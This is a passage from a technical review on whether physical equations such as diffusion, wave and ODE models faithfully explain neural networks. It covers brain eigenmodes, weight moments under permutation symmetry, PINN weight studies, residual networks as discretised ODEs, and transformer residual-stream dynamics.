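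The equation therefore correctly identifies a short-range and a long-range interaction and predicts the effect of removing cells, but it is not faithful to the mechanism. An experimenter who took it literally would look for a diffusing molecule to block, when the better target is the length of the protrusions. An equation for a neural network could likewise describe the pattern of influence between tokens or units correctly but be wrong about what transmits that influence.

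### Waves in the human brain

The most instructive recent dispute concerns the brain, where no one can set each cell at will. The usual view is that its large-scale activity depends on the connectome, the intricate network of nerve fibres between regions. Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, argued that the shape of the brain's folded outer layer, the cortex, matters more. They treated activity as waves on a continuous sheet. A sheet of a given shape has natural patterns of vibration, called modes, like the harmonics of a violin string. Pang and colleagues calculated them from

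∇²ψ = −λψ

where ∇² measures the curvature of a pattern ψ across the surface and λ is larger for finer patterns. (Diffusion on the same surface would make each of these patterns fade at a rate proportional to λ.)

Pang and colleagues then tried to rebuild brain scans of 255 people by adding up modes. Ten modes gave a correlation of at least 0.38 with the measured activity, and about 100 gave 0.80. Modes calculated from the connectome did worse. A wave model with one fixed and one adjustable parameter matched resting activity at least as well as a connectome-based model with 15 fixed and four adjustable ones. They said they couldn't rule out a role for complex connections, but concluded that the large-scale patterns don't require them.

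Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, tested whether the fit depended on the brain's particular shape. They rotated the activity maps at random around a sphere and projected them back onto the cortex. The modes rebuilt these misplaced maps about as well as the real ones. Modes of a plain sphere and of random bulbous shapes also did about as well as those of the cortex. Damage to nerve fibres can also change brain function without changing the surface's shape, which is hard to explain by shape alone.

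Pang and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature* (2023) that rotation was the wrong null model, that is, the wrong picture of what the data would look like if the theory were false. Rotating a map barely changes its mixture of broad and fine patterns, and how accurately the modes can rebuild the map depends on that mixture. The modes did clearly worse on artificial maps that kept only the local smoothness of the real ones. The cortex also resembles a sphere at coarse scales, so a sphere is a poor example of an unbrainlike object. Modes of an armadillo, a horse and a dragon did worse than those of the cortex. Pang and colleagues added that a pancake's modes might reproduce the vibrations of a drum, yet the drum's own shape still constrains its sound. They defend the claim that shape matters fairly well, but they also concede that the fit can hardly distinguish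 the folds of the cortex from a smooth ball.

The comparison with the connectome fared less well. Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024), in *Eigenmodes of the brain*, rebuilt the connectomes of the same people with established corrections, such as keeping the strength of each connection and not just its presence. The rival model caught up:

| Modes calculated from | Accuracy at rest | Accuracy during tasks |
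|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' connectome | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Improved connectome | 74.8% | 84.0% |
| Shape of the cortex | 75.5% | 83.1% |

Such scores can't establish which mechanism produced the data. *Structural Eigenmodes of the Brain to Improve the Source Localization of EEG* (2026) used artificial seizures, generated by a model whose regions interact through a connectome. Modes based on brain shape performed about as well as modes based on that connectome, and reconstructed the seizures with fewer patterns. The researchers knew that the connectome coupled the regions because they had built the model that way, but the quality of the fit would not have revealed it.

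Maran, Müller and Fulcher (2026), in *Modeling the influences of non-local connectomic projections on geometrically constrained cortical dynamics*, propose that each side is right under different conditions. In their simulations, waves travel across a continuous sheet while fast fibres link distant points. The fibres strongly shape the response to a brief stimulus over milliseconds but contribute little to spontaneous fluctuations over seconds, the timescale of most of the scans in the dispute. This result comes from an idealised flat sheet and has not yet been confirmed by measurement, but it turns the question of which model is right into a testable claim about when each is good enough.

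### Conditions for a faithful explanation

These cases suggest six conditions that an equation must meet to explain a neural network faithfully. An equation that meets only some of them may still be useful, for example for forecasting, but its advocates should claim only that it is useful.

1. Its parts are identifiable. Researchers can say what in the network corresponds to the field, to positions and neighbours, and to each coefficient, and they fix this map before the test. If they leave parts out, they show that those parts make no difference.
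2. It predicts data that played no role in the fit, preferably from inputs of a different kind, such as texts with new names.
3. Interventions come out as predicted. If someone edits the weights so that the supposed diffusion coefficient doubles, a narrow peak should reach a given width in half as many layers.
4. Its range of validity is explicit. Advocates state for which layers, inputs and sizes of network the equation holds, and how large its errors are there.
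5. It beats simpler rivals and suitable null models. The rivals deserve as much care as the favourite. One useful null model is the same equation fitted to a network with random weights, since a match that is equally good there reveals nothing about what the network learned.
6. It answers the question that someone asked. An equation for how differences between units fade may correctly describe what a network does to most of its inputs. A person whose loan application the network rejected wants to know which entry in the application led to the rejection, and for that the equation would have to trace the decision back to the entry.

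## Reading a network's weights as flow and diffusion

In the boldest version of the claim, Succi argues that the weight matrix of an ordinary layer, though not designed to be physical, already describes how fast the layer carries a signal along and how widely it spreads the signal. If this is right, this reading applies to networks already in use, without rebuilding them or fitting anything to their activity. Succi and his co-workers have since looked for such structure in trained networks and found very little.

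### From a layer to a diffusion equation

Succi starts from a relaxation equation, which describes a quantity that drifts towards a target:

∂z/∂t = −γ (z − f(Wz − b))

Here z is the list of hidden values, f(Wz − b) is what an ordinary layer would compute from them, and γ sets how fast z approaches that target. Coffee relaxes towards room temperature in the same way, except that the target here moves as z changes. A computer that solves the equation in time steps of length Δt computes

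new z = (1 − ω) × old z + ω × f(W × old z − b)

where ω is γ times Δt. With ω at 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap. With ω at 1, the old value drops out and only the formula for an ordinary layer remains. Passing a signal through the network therefore amounts to solving the relaxation equation with one step of full relaxation per layer.

Succi then gives the units positions. Unit i sits at a point qᵢ on a line, and the weight from unit j to unit i becomes the value of a function W(q, q′), called a kernel, at their two positions. If the activity varies smoothly along the line, we can estimate its value at a distance r from q using its value, slope and curvature at q. This is a Taylor expansion:

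z(q + r) ≈ z + r ∂z/∂q + (r²/2) ∂²z/∂q²

Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

weighted sum ≈ W₀ z + W₁ ∂z/∂q + (W₂/2) ∂²z/∂q²

The coefficients are the kernel's moments. W₀ is the sum of the weights, W₁ the sum of each weight times its distance r, and W₂ the sum of each weight times r². Succi interprets W₀ as a local rescaling of the signal, W₁ as a speed of propagation and W₂ as a diffusion coefficient. The next moment, W₃, produces dispersion, in which broad and fine patterns travel at different speeds, and W₄ produces a stronger kind of smoothing called hyper-diffusion. The activation function then acts on the result at each point.

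For example, the lopsided stencil from the rod gives the left neighbour (r = −1) a weight of 0.25, the point itself 0.6, and the right neighbour (r = +1) 0.15.

W₀ = 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 1
W₁ = −0.25 + 0.15 = −0.1
W₂ = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4

The signal keeps its total size because W₀ is 1. In the advection equation the slope has the coefficient −c, so the speed c is 0.1, a tenth of a grid space to the right per layer. The diffusion coefficient is half of W₂, or 0.2. (Succi applies the name to W₂ itself and, in his own example, swaps the weights of the left and right neighbours. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, a later paper that he co-wrote, has the correct weights: D + U/2 on the left, 1 − 2D in the middle and D − U/2 on the right, where U is the speed.)

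This arithmetic is reliable when the positions are physical locations. *PDE-Net* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) used it to learn equations from measurements taken on a grid. The method holds some moments of each filter fixed during training, which guarantees that the filter approximates a chosen derivative, and the approximation improves as the grid gets finer. Each grid point is a place where someone could measure a physical quantity, whereas the positions in Succi's line of hidden units have no such independent meaning.

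### The same network in a different order

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, use the term permutation symmetry for the fact that shuffling hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the exact rule. If the table P reorders the units of a layer, then

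new W = P W, new b = P b, new W of the next layer = (old W of the next layer) Pᵀ

The first two changes reorder the units. The last one makes the next layer take each value from its new position. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and the network's output is the same for all of them.

Take five units joined by the lopsided stencil and list them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 in every layer. Unit 3 now stands second. Its old left neighbour, unit 2, is two places to its right, and its old right neighbour, unit 4, is three places to its right. Its first moment becomes 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.95, and its second becomes 4 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.15 = 2.35. For the three units that have two neighbours, the physical reading changes as follows:

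| Unit | Speed before | Diffusion before | Speed after | Diffusion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.425 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.95 | 1.175 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.425 |

If unit 3 starts at 1 and the others at 0, then after one layer the five units hold 0, 0.15, 0.6, 0.25, 0 in the old order and 0, 0.6, 0, 0.15, 0.25 in the new one. Each unit has the same value as before, but according to its moments, the signal at unit 3 now moves left at nearly one place per layer and spreads about six times as fast.

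The reordering doesn't change W₀, because W₀ doesn't depend on distance. But in networks that use tanh, reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it also reverses the sign of the unit's moments, including W₀. The network's output stays the same because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

Without residual connections, we can also reorder the units within each layer separately, so it is unclear which unit in one layer is the "same" unit in the next. The relaxation equation depends on this matching because it subtracts each unit's old value from its target. When ω is 1, the computation multiplies the old value by zero, so it doesn't link a unit to the one with the same index in the next layer.

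### Smooth activity and short steps

Even if the units had a fixed order, the Taylor expansion would work only if activity varied smoothly along it. Suppose a unit averages itself and the two nearest units on each side, with weights of 0.2. Its moments are W₀ = 1, W₁ = 0 and W₂ = 2, so its diffusion coefficient is 1. If the five values are 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, the average is 2. The diffusion formula gives the same result, 0 + 1 × (1 − 0 + 1) = 2, where the first 0 is the unit's own value. But if the values are 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, the average is 0.2 and the formula gives 1 + 1 × (−1 − 2 − 1) = −3.

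Adding more moments improves the estimate, but the first 100 moments of a row of 100 weights contain the same information as the weights themselves. The physical reading is therefore simpler than the weights only if the first few moments suffice. They suffice only when activity is smooth over the whole distance the weights cover, which in an ordinary layer is the layer's full width.

Full relaxation in a single layer is a valid numerical step, but it is also too long to follow the continuous equation closely. If the target stayed fixed, the exact solution of the relaxation equation would close 63 per cent of the gap in the time 1/γ, whereas the layer closes all of it. Succi suggests treating ω as an adjustable parameter. Small values would turn the network into a kind of residual network, for which the comparison of depth with time is better founded. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical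 Systems* also concedes that a network of finite depth need not settle at the equation's resting state, since it is trained only to produce the right output at the last layer.

### Filters with real positions

The relabelling objection does not apply to convolutions. A convolution's weights belong to pixel offsets, such as "one to the left", which are fixed before training starts, so moments of these weights mean the same thing in every network.

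In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) measured eight typical spatial filters from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an image classifier. Earlier work had found that these eight could replace the network's thousands of trained seven-by-seven-pixel filters with comparable accuracy. One is a round blob that blurs the image. Its variance, a measure of squared width, is nearly the same horizontally (2.38) and vertically (2.36). Blurring an image with a bell-shaped filter has the same effect as letting its brightness diffuse for a fixed time, so this filter performs a diffusion step. Another sharpens the image by subtracting the curvature of its brightness, which is diffusion in reverse. The other six measure how steeply the brightness changes in one direction, so they respond to edges.

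In theory, two of these edge filters should have twice as much variance along the direction they measure as across it, and the measured ratios are 2.1 and 2.0. Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced the learned filters throughout the network with eight mathematically ideal ones and got almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This is strong evidence because they changed the supposed mechanism and checked the network's behaviour.

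It also shows how sensitive moments are to small stray weights far from the centre. The ideal blob that worked best has a variance of only about 0.37. Most of the difference from the learned filter's variance comes from small weights near the filter's edge, because a weight three pixels from the centre counts nine times as much as an equal weight one pixel away. The method had to correct for these weights even in a tidy filter of 49 weights.

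The physical reading also covers only a small part of the network. In this design, spatial filters work on each channel (one of many parallel versions of the image) separately, and other weights then mix the channels at each pixel. With 768 channels, as in the network's widest stage, a basic layer of this type has about 38,000 spatial weights and 590,000 mixing weights. Diffusion can describe how information moves across the image, but not how the network combines edges into an ear or a wheel, because the channels have no order.

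### Searching for an order

For ordinary layers, a defender of Succi's reading could search for an order of the units that makes the weights smooth. *Integral Neural Networks* (Solodskikh, Kurbanov and colleagues, 2023) does this for a practical reason. It treats a layer as an integral over a continuous unit index from 0 to 1, much like Succi's kernel, so that one can sample the same layer at 100 points or at 60 and get a network of either size.

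To convert a trained network, one reorders its units so that each has incoming weights similar to those of the next. Finding this order is a travelling salesman problem, with units as cities and the differences between their weights as distances. Because of permutation symmetry, the reordering doesn't change the network's output. Smooth weights would also make the activity smooth, because two units with nearly equal incoming weights and biases respond almost identically to every input. A successful search would therefore supply both premises that ordinary layers lack, smooth weights and smooth activity.

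The reordering does help. Solodskikh and colleagues compressed three image classifiers by 40 per cent, with and without it:

| Network | Accuracy with reordering | Accuracy without reordering |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| NIN | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| VGG-11 | 88.7% | 85.2% |

Some networks' weights can be ordered more smoothly than others. *NeRN* (2022) notes that weights lack the smoothness of images and videos, and *Neural Metamorphosis* (2024) adds that an order that smooths one layer can disturb the next, because each unit corresponds to a row in one layer's weight table and a column in the other's. If the weights are close to random, searching for a better order helps little, because a hundred random lists of a hundred numbers are all about equally far apart, so no order puts very similar ones side by side.

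A search also gives the units an order but no distances between them. Solodskikh and colleagues first space the units evenly and then, in the compression test, let a tuning procedure move them. Different spacings would give the same network different speeds and diffusion coefficients. These three papers use smoothness to store or resize networks and do not interpret the reordered weights as transport. That interpretation would require an independent rule for setting the spacing, and evidence that the same search finds less structure in a network with random weights.

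### Looking for the equation in trained weights

Succi and his co-workers tested their expectation on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN takes a position, and often a time, as input and returns the value of a physical field there. Training penalises the network for violating an equation that researchers know in advance, so PINNs seem like a good place to look for traces of that equation.

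*Is the end of insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, 2025) examines a PINN for a gas so thin that its molecules travel a long way between collisions. The Boltzmann equation, which tracks how many molecules move at each velocity at each point, governs such a gas. The network has nine hidden layers of 100 units. It takes two coordinates and a measure of the gas's thinness, and returns the velocity, pressure and stresses as the gas flows past an array of cylinders. The distribution of weights in the deepest layer was close to a bell curve centred on zero. The departures from the curve were statistically significant but small, and Tucny, Durve and Succi could see no trace of the Boltzmann equation in them. Writing the equation on a grid would produce a table with its weights in bands along the diagonal, and the paper calls it naive to have expected that pattern in the network.

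They also list reasons why a trace might be missing. Rescaling the velocities removed their direction, and a penalty on the weights favored using many of them. Most of the training signal came from simulated data. The physics terms counted a tenth as much as the data, and they expressed the conservation of mass and momentum, not the full Boltzmann equation.

*Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems*, by Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi, compares networks that solve the same problem from different random starting weights. One of its problems is Burgers' equation:

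∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Each part of a wave moves at a speed equal to its own height, so tall parts catch up with low ones and the front steepens until diffusion, with coefficient ν, halts the process. Without diffusion the front becomes a sudden jump, or shock. The other problem is an Eikonal equation, whose solution here is either the time remaining or the distance to the nearest end of an interval, whichever is smaller. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi trained ten networks for each case:

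| Equation | Hidden layers | Average error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers with diffusion | 8 of 100 units | 0.0019 in every run | ten correct solutions |
| Burgers without diffusion | 8 of 100 units | 0.135 to 0.142 | ten wrong solutions |
| Eikonal | 2 of 20 units | 0.00002 to 0.00027 in nine runs, 0.275 in one | nine correct solutions |

In the first case the solutions agreed closely, with a largest error at any test point of 0.026 to 0.043, but the weights were uncorrelated. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi measured the cosine similarity of the weight tables from two runs, which is 1 for tables that are identical up to scale and about 0 for unrelated ones. For weights between hidden layers, it ranged from −0.011 to 0.015, and other pairs of runs gave similar values. The weights of the networks that failed on the shock were also uncorrelated, with similarities from −0.024 to 0.023,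 even though these networks all converged on nearly the same wrong answer.

The singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions, were more consistent and varied little from run to run. A few directions stood out in each layer. In *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared the singular values from the two Burgers problems with those of random tables. Most followed the random pattern, but there was a steep drop after the largest few. The networks that failed deviated more from randomness than those that succeeded.

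In the Eikonal networks, a few units were much more active than the rest, but they were different units in each run. The failed run had the weakest activity, and no units stood out. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi conclude that no unit has a role tied to the problem and that training can reach the same solution along many separate paths.

### Why the missing stencil is no surprise

A PINN has no grid points for a stencil to connect. To compute the field at x = 0.6, it takes the number 0.6 as an input to the first layer, and all 100 units process it. This calculation doesn't use the field's value at x = 0.59. Physical time is also an input, so the layers don't correspond to moments in the wave's evolution. Even if the hidden layers followed a diffusion equation, it wouldn't have to resemble the equation the network solves.

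Tucny, Durve and Succi recognise that the analogy needs units in a meaningful order. They think such an order is more plausible in their case because the coordinates lie on a regular grid. But that grid orders the training examples, and since every example passes through the same 100 units, it does not by itself order the units.

We should also expect the low correlations. Two unrelated tables of 10,000 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.01, the size of the measured values. A network compared with a copy of itself with the units renumbered would score about the same. The measurement therefore can't distinguish networks that learned different solutions from networks that learned the same solution with the units in a different order. The finding about prominent Eikonal units has the same weakness, since unit 7 in one run may have the same function as unit 12 in another.

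To settle the matter, researchers would have to align the units first. Horioka and colleagues did this for neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene and, like PINNs, take a position as input. When they shuffled the units of a trained network, their method recovered the original order perfectly. They also averaged the weights of two networks trained on the same scene from different starting weights. Without alignment, the averaged network produced images with a typical pixel error of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Aligning the units by their weights reduced the error to 0.20, and aligning them by their activity reduced it to 0.16. The images were still slightly blurred, so the match was incomplete, but the separately trained networks had far more in common than an entry-by-entry comparison would suggest. Ganguly, Ansumali and Succi did not align their networks. Their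 networks for Burgers' equation use tanh, so an alignment would have to match the units' signs as well as their order.

The bell curves are more informative, because reordering the units moves weights around without changing their values, so a hidden stencil would still show up in a histogram of those values. A stencil with three weights per unit has at most 298 non-zero entries in a table of 10,000, so the histogram would have a huge spike at zero. The gas network's curve is smooth and has no such spike, which rules out a sparse stencil under any ordering of the units.

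A bell-curve distribution of weights doesn't rule out structure spread over many weights, because the distribution ignores where each weight sits. In the preprint of their paper, Tucny, Durve and Succi argue that a product of bell-curve tables is effectively random, so a deeper search would be unlikely to find any order. But randomly rotating the input and output coordinates of the diffusion table for 100 points makes its entries follow a bell curve, and the table still performs a diffusion step in the rotated coordinates.

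Singular values can detect this kind of disguise because rotation and reordering don't change them. For the diffusion step with r at 0.2, they all lie between 0.2 and 1. The singular values of a large square random table range from their maximum almost down to zero, and those of the Burgers networks broadly follow this random pattern. This is evidence against a disguised diffusion step of that strength in those layers. The agreement between runs is less informative, because any two large random tables of the same kind have nearly the same singular values. The effects of training are more likely to appear in the few large singular values that stand out.

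Some of the randomness may be left over from the start of training. Tucny and colleagues started the Burgers networks with weights drawn uniformly from an interval. A statistic called kurtosis is 1.8 for such a flat distribution and 3 for a bell curve. In the seventh hidden layer, it was 1.97 after training on the equation with diffusion and 1.99 on the one without, so the distribution of weights there still looked much like the initial one. Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones would show more directly what the networks learned.

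### What happens when the weights are a stencil

In the same paper, Tucny and colleagues also test a prediction based on the analogy, and it holds. They set the weights of a small network by hand, using the stencil formula with speed and diffusion coefficient both at 1. Each unit then takes 1.5 times its left neighbour's value, minus its own value, plus 0.5 times its right neighbour's value. The network has 15 layers of 8 units, and the last unit in each layer counts as a neighbour of the first.

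Numerical analysts would expect instability, because a diffusion coefficient of 1 is twice the limit for a stable step. If the units alternate between +a and −a, a unit at +a becomes −1.5a − a − 0.5a = −3a, so without the activation function the pattern would change sign and triple in every layer. The network's signal developed this checkerboard pattern, as did a direct numerical solution. The activation function, tanh, kept the values between −1 and 1 but didn't stop them from changing sign.

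Tucny and colleagues then solved the same equation by other methods. The Crank-Nicolson method, which computes each step from both the old and the new values, shrinks the alternating pattern to a third of its size at each step. Their fourth-order Runge-Kutta solution was also stable, although for this equation that method needs steps shorter than about 0.7. They conclude that an ordinary network behaves like an explicit scheme, which computes each step from the old values alone, and has the same instabilities.

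The conclusion is sound for a network with these weights, and it is useful because numerical stability theory predicts a failure before anyone runs the network. It does not extend to the trained PINNs, because the experiment did not use their weights. Tucny and colleagues also ran 64-layer networks with random weights. The signal oscillated with 16 units per layer and settled down with 32, which they interpret as a sign that the network is sensitive to its discretisation. However, adding units with random weights does not bring a network closer to one particular equation, as adding grid points does for a solver.

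Succi's paper also proposes a way to design new networks that avoids most of these difficulties. A designer could train only the speed, diffusion and reaction coefficients and compute the weights from them. That takes three numbers for the whole network if the coefficients are constant, or three per unit if they vary from place to place. The units in such a network would have a definite order, which we could recover even after shuffling them, up to reversal, by following the connections from neighbour to neighbour. The coefficients would then have the physical meaning that Succi wants for weights in general. He leaves open which tasks networks with so few adjustable numbers could learn.

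## Whether depth behaves like time in trained networks

Succi's reading of an ordinary layer needs an order for the hidden units and a rule matching each unit in one layer to a unit in the next. Residual networks supply the rule because each layer adds a correction to its input, so unit 7 after a layer is the old unit 7 plus a correction. The order is unnecessary if the equation contains no positions. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes how a list of numbers changes in time without referring to neighbours, so comparing depth with time through an ODE does not depend on how we number the units. The comparison does require trained layers to behave like short steps of one continuous process, which researchers can test.

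### What the comparison requires

Euler's method is the simplest way to solve an ODE of the form dz/dt = G(z, t). It moves time forward in steps of length Δt:

new z = old z + Δt × G(old z, t)

A typical residual layer computes

new z = old z + δ × f(W × old z − b)

where the scaling factor δ takes the place of the time step. In a network of L layers, layer k corresponds to the time k/L, so a signal enters at time 0 and leaves at time 1.

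Any layer whose output is the same size as its input fits this notation, as the triviality objection showed. The comparison is informative only if adding layers brings the network closer to one fixed equation. This requires the corrections to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L, since L steps have to fit into one unit of time. The weights must also change smoothly with depth, so that neighbouring layers differ less as L grows.

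*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives a small example in which short steps alone do not make depth behave like time. Each of N layers adds θ²/N to the signal, where θ is a single weight that alternates between 1 and −1 from layer to layer. Since θ² is 1 in every layer, a signal that starts at 0 ends at 1. An ODE also needs weights for the times between layers. If we interpolate linearly between the layers' weights, θ passes through 0 and θ² averages 1/3. The ODE therefore ends at 1/3 rather than 1, however many layers the network has.

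Two solutions of a smooth ODE also can't cross, so if z is a single number, a larger input always leads to a larger output. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer networks on two simple functions. In the network that learned x²/2, which preserves the order of positive inputs, the signals followed smooth paths that did not meet. In the one that learned −x²/2, which reverses the order, the paths were jagged and crossed.

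### Weights in very deep networks

For several years, researchers used the continuous picture without checking whether trained weights met its conditions. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained networks of many depths and measured how the weights changed as layers were added. Their deepest networks had 10,321 layers for an artificial task with ten input numbers, 942 for handwritten digits compressed to 25 numbers each, and 121 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. ResNet-152, a well-known image network, has 50 by the same count. Most of the networks were already accurate with 15 layers, and the researchers used the extreme depths only to reveal the trend.

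| Type of layer | How sizes scale with depth L | Weights from layer to layer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | δ as L^−0.7, weights as L^−0.2 to L^−0.3 | smooth | ordinary equation |
| Fully connected, ReLU | trend in δ × weights as L^−0.8 to L^−0.9 | smooth trend plus a random-walk part | stochastic equation |
| Convolutional, ReLU | outer weights as L^−0.1, inner weights constant | a few large weights | neither |

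With tanh, doubling the depth multiplies δ by about 0.62 and the weights by 0.81 to 0.87, so the correction roughly halves, as it should if the step is half as long. The weights also varied smoothly from layer to layer, although the training procedure did not reward smoothness. These networks come closest to the continuous picture, but their limit is not the equation researchers had expected. The inputs to tanh shrink with depth, and tanh is nearly proportional to small inputs, so the activation function drops out and leaves a linear equation. The whole network then reduces to one table of weights and one list of biases. This limit therefore leaves out whatever a finite network achieves through its activation function.

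In the ReLU networks, by contrast, the weights jumped from one layer to the next, and only their running total settled into a definite curve, which was as jagged as the path of a random walker. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the jumps mattered by replacing each weight with its smooth trend. This made no difference to the error in the tanh networks but raised it about tenfold in the ReLU networks, so the ReLU networks' accuracy depends partly on the irregular part of their weights.

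An equation with such an irregular part is a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random kick at each small step. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) proves the convergence to ordinary and stochastic equations in detail, and calls the stochastic case diffusive. The word can mislead, because nothing spreads between neighbouring units, and a trained network applies the same kicks to every input, so its output isn't random. The proofs assume a smooth activation function, such as a rounded-off ReLU, and it is not obvious that a limit still exists as the rounding shrinks to zero.

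In the convolutional networks, a limited number of weights stayed large no matter how many layers the network had, and large weights cause jumps that no continuous equation reproduces. This result counts most against comparing depth to time, because these were the only networks in the study that resembled those in practical use. The contrast between tanh and ReLU is also less clear than it looks, because all layers of a tanh network shared one δ, while each ReLU layer had its own, which often changed sign from one layer to the next.

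### When training preserves the limit

Two groups have proved that training can keep a network close to an ODE if it starts close to one. Sander and colleagues consider networks that have no activation function and multiply each correction by 1/N, where N is the depth. If the initial error is small and the weights of neighbouring layers start within a fixed multiple of 1/N of each other, they stay that close throughout training. As the depth grows, the network then approaches an ODE, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

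*Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this to networks with a smooth activation function. The result holds for any fixed training time if the training procedure caps the size of each change to the weights. For unlimited training, the width of the layers must grow in proportion to the number of training examples. In both cases the initial weights must vary smoothly with depth, as they do when every layer starts with the same random weights. Designers usually draw each layer's initial weights independently, which violates this condition.

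Marion and colleagues compared the two ways of starting on CIFAR-10, judging by eye whether the final weights were smooth:

| Activation function | Accuracy, same start in all layers | Accuracy, independent start | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.6% | only with the same start |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 79.9% | 85.7% | only with the same start |
| ReLU | 88.1% | 88.4% | never |

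The theory correctly predicts which networks end up smooth, but the networks that approximate an ODE are not the most accurate. With GELU, the continuous structure lowers accuracy by almost six percentage points. Short steps seem to lower it much less than smooth weights do. When Sander and colleagues added the factor 1/N to a standard 101-layer image network, its accuracy stayed at 95.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and went from 77.8 to 77.9 per cent on ImageNet.

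### Halving the step

The most direct test is one that engineers use to check numerical solutions. We replace each layer with two copies that each make half the correction, and see whether the output stays nearly the same. Suppose a layer adds −0.1 times its input to that input. It turns 1 into 0.9, and two half-strength copies give 0.9025, so the layer passes. With −1.5 instead, the layer turns 1 into −0.5, but two half-strength copies give 0.0625. The continuous equation misdescribes this layer because its output depends on taking the correction in one full step.

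We can double the number of layers in two ways. Repeating each layer tests only whether that layer's correction is small enough. Inserting new layers with weights halfway between those of their neighbours also tests whether the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer.

Sander and colleagues ran a similar test on networks whose layers share the same weights within each stage. They trained a network with four blocks of layers per stage on CIFAR-10 and another with eight on ImageNet, then copied the weights into deeper networks with correspondingly smaller corrections. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.25 per cent to no less than 94.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 73.1 per cent to no less than 72 on ImageNet. These networks behave like ODE solvers, but their smoothness was built in by sharing weights.

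If the steps are short enough, a computer can run the layers backwards and recover each earlier state from the later one, which saves memory during training. Sander and colleagues tried this in the 23-block stage of the standard 101-layer network on ImageNet, and training failed. In their analysis, the error in running backwards depends on the size of each block's correction, not on how smoothly the corrections change with depth, so 23 blocks were too few to make the steps short enough.

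In October 2026, Fan, Zhu and colleagues extended the question to pretrained language models. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, they converted two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, to continuous depth. They treated the correction from each attention or feed-forward layer as the right-hand side of its own ODE, so the original layer is one Euler step of length 1. They replaced that step with two half-steps of a more accurate method. Each half-step first makes a trial move to its midpoint, then uses the correction computed there. Each layer therefore runs four times, with its original weights.

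Before retraining, Fan and colleagues multiplied the weights of one layer at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. For most layers, the converted model predicted text best with a factor close to 1, so the old weights were a reasonable starting point. This test compares converted models with one another, whereas the halving test would compare the converted model with the original. The researchers then retrained all the weights for 100,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens to adapt them to the new computation. Finally, they fine-tuned the result separately for each of eight scientific tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction.

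The smaller converted model averaged 17.8 per cent exact answers, against 10.1 per cent for its conventional counterpart. The larger one averaged 24.3 per cent, against 13.4 per cent. A control also ran every layer four times and received the same additional training, but repeated the layers in a plain loop. It reached 12.0 per cent, so the way of combining the four runs appears to matter.

This result supports the design, but it is weak evidence that the original models were already following a continuous path. If they had been, finer steps would have barely changed their answers, and 20 billion tokens of retraining would have had little to adapt. Fan and colleagues don't claim that they were. They describe the converted model as continuous only in pieces, with a separate equation for each layer, and present continuous depth as a design choice.

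### Following a state through the layers

Researchers can treat depth as time without assuming a continuous limit, because a sequence of layers is already a dynamical system with discrete steps, and the tools for studying such systems apply to it. In a transformer, researchers can follow the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds a correction. Such studies may explain the course of the processing, for example how strongly each layer changes the state, or its content, meaning which facts or features lead to the answer.

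In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026), Fernando and Guitchounts examined how small disturbances grow or shrink through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each layer they calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each input number changes each output number. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows how a disturbance has changed by the last layer.

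In Llama, disturbances can start in 4,096 independent directions, but only about seven effectively survive all 32 layers. In Gemma, about six survive 42 layers. In OLMo, the number is about 326 before training and about 42 after, so the model learned this narrowing. Fernando and Guitchounts also removed the part of each table that lets a layer temporarily amplify disturbances. They kept the table's eigenvalues, which set the long-run growth if the same table acts repeatedly. This raised the number of surviving directions in Llama from seven to 45. The experiment tests what causes the narrowing within the linear approximation, but not in the running model.

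They also found that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which means that the layer rotates the state as well as stretching it. This figure alone is little evidence of what training produced, because about 99 per cent of the eigenvalues of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would also come in complex pairs.

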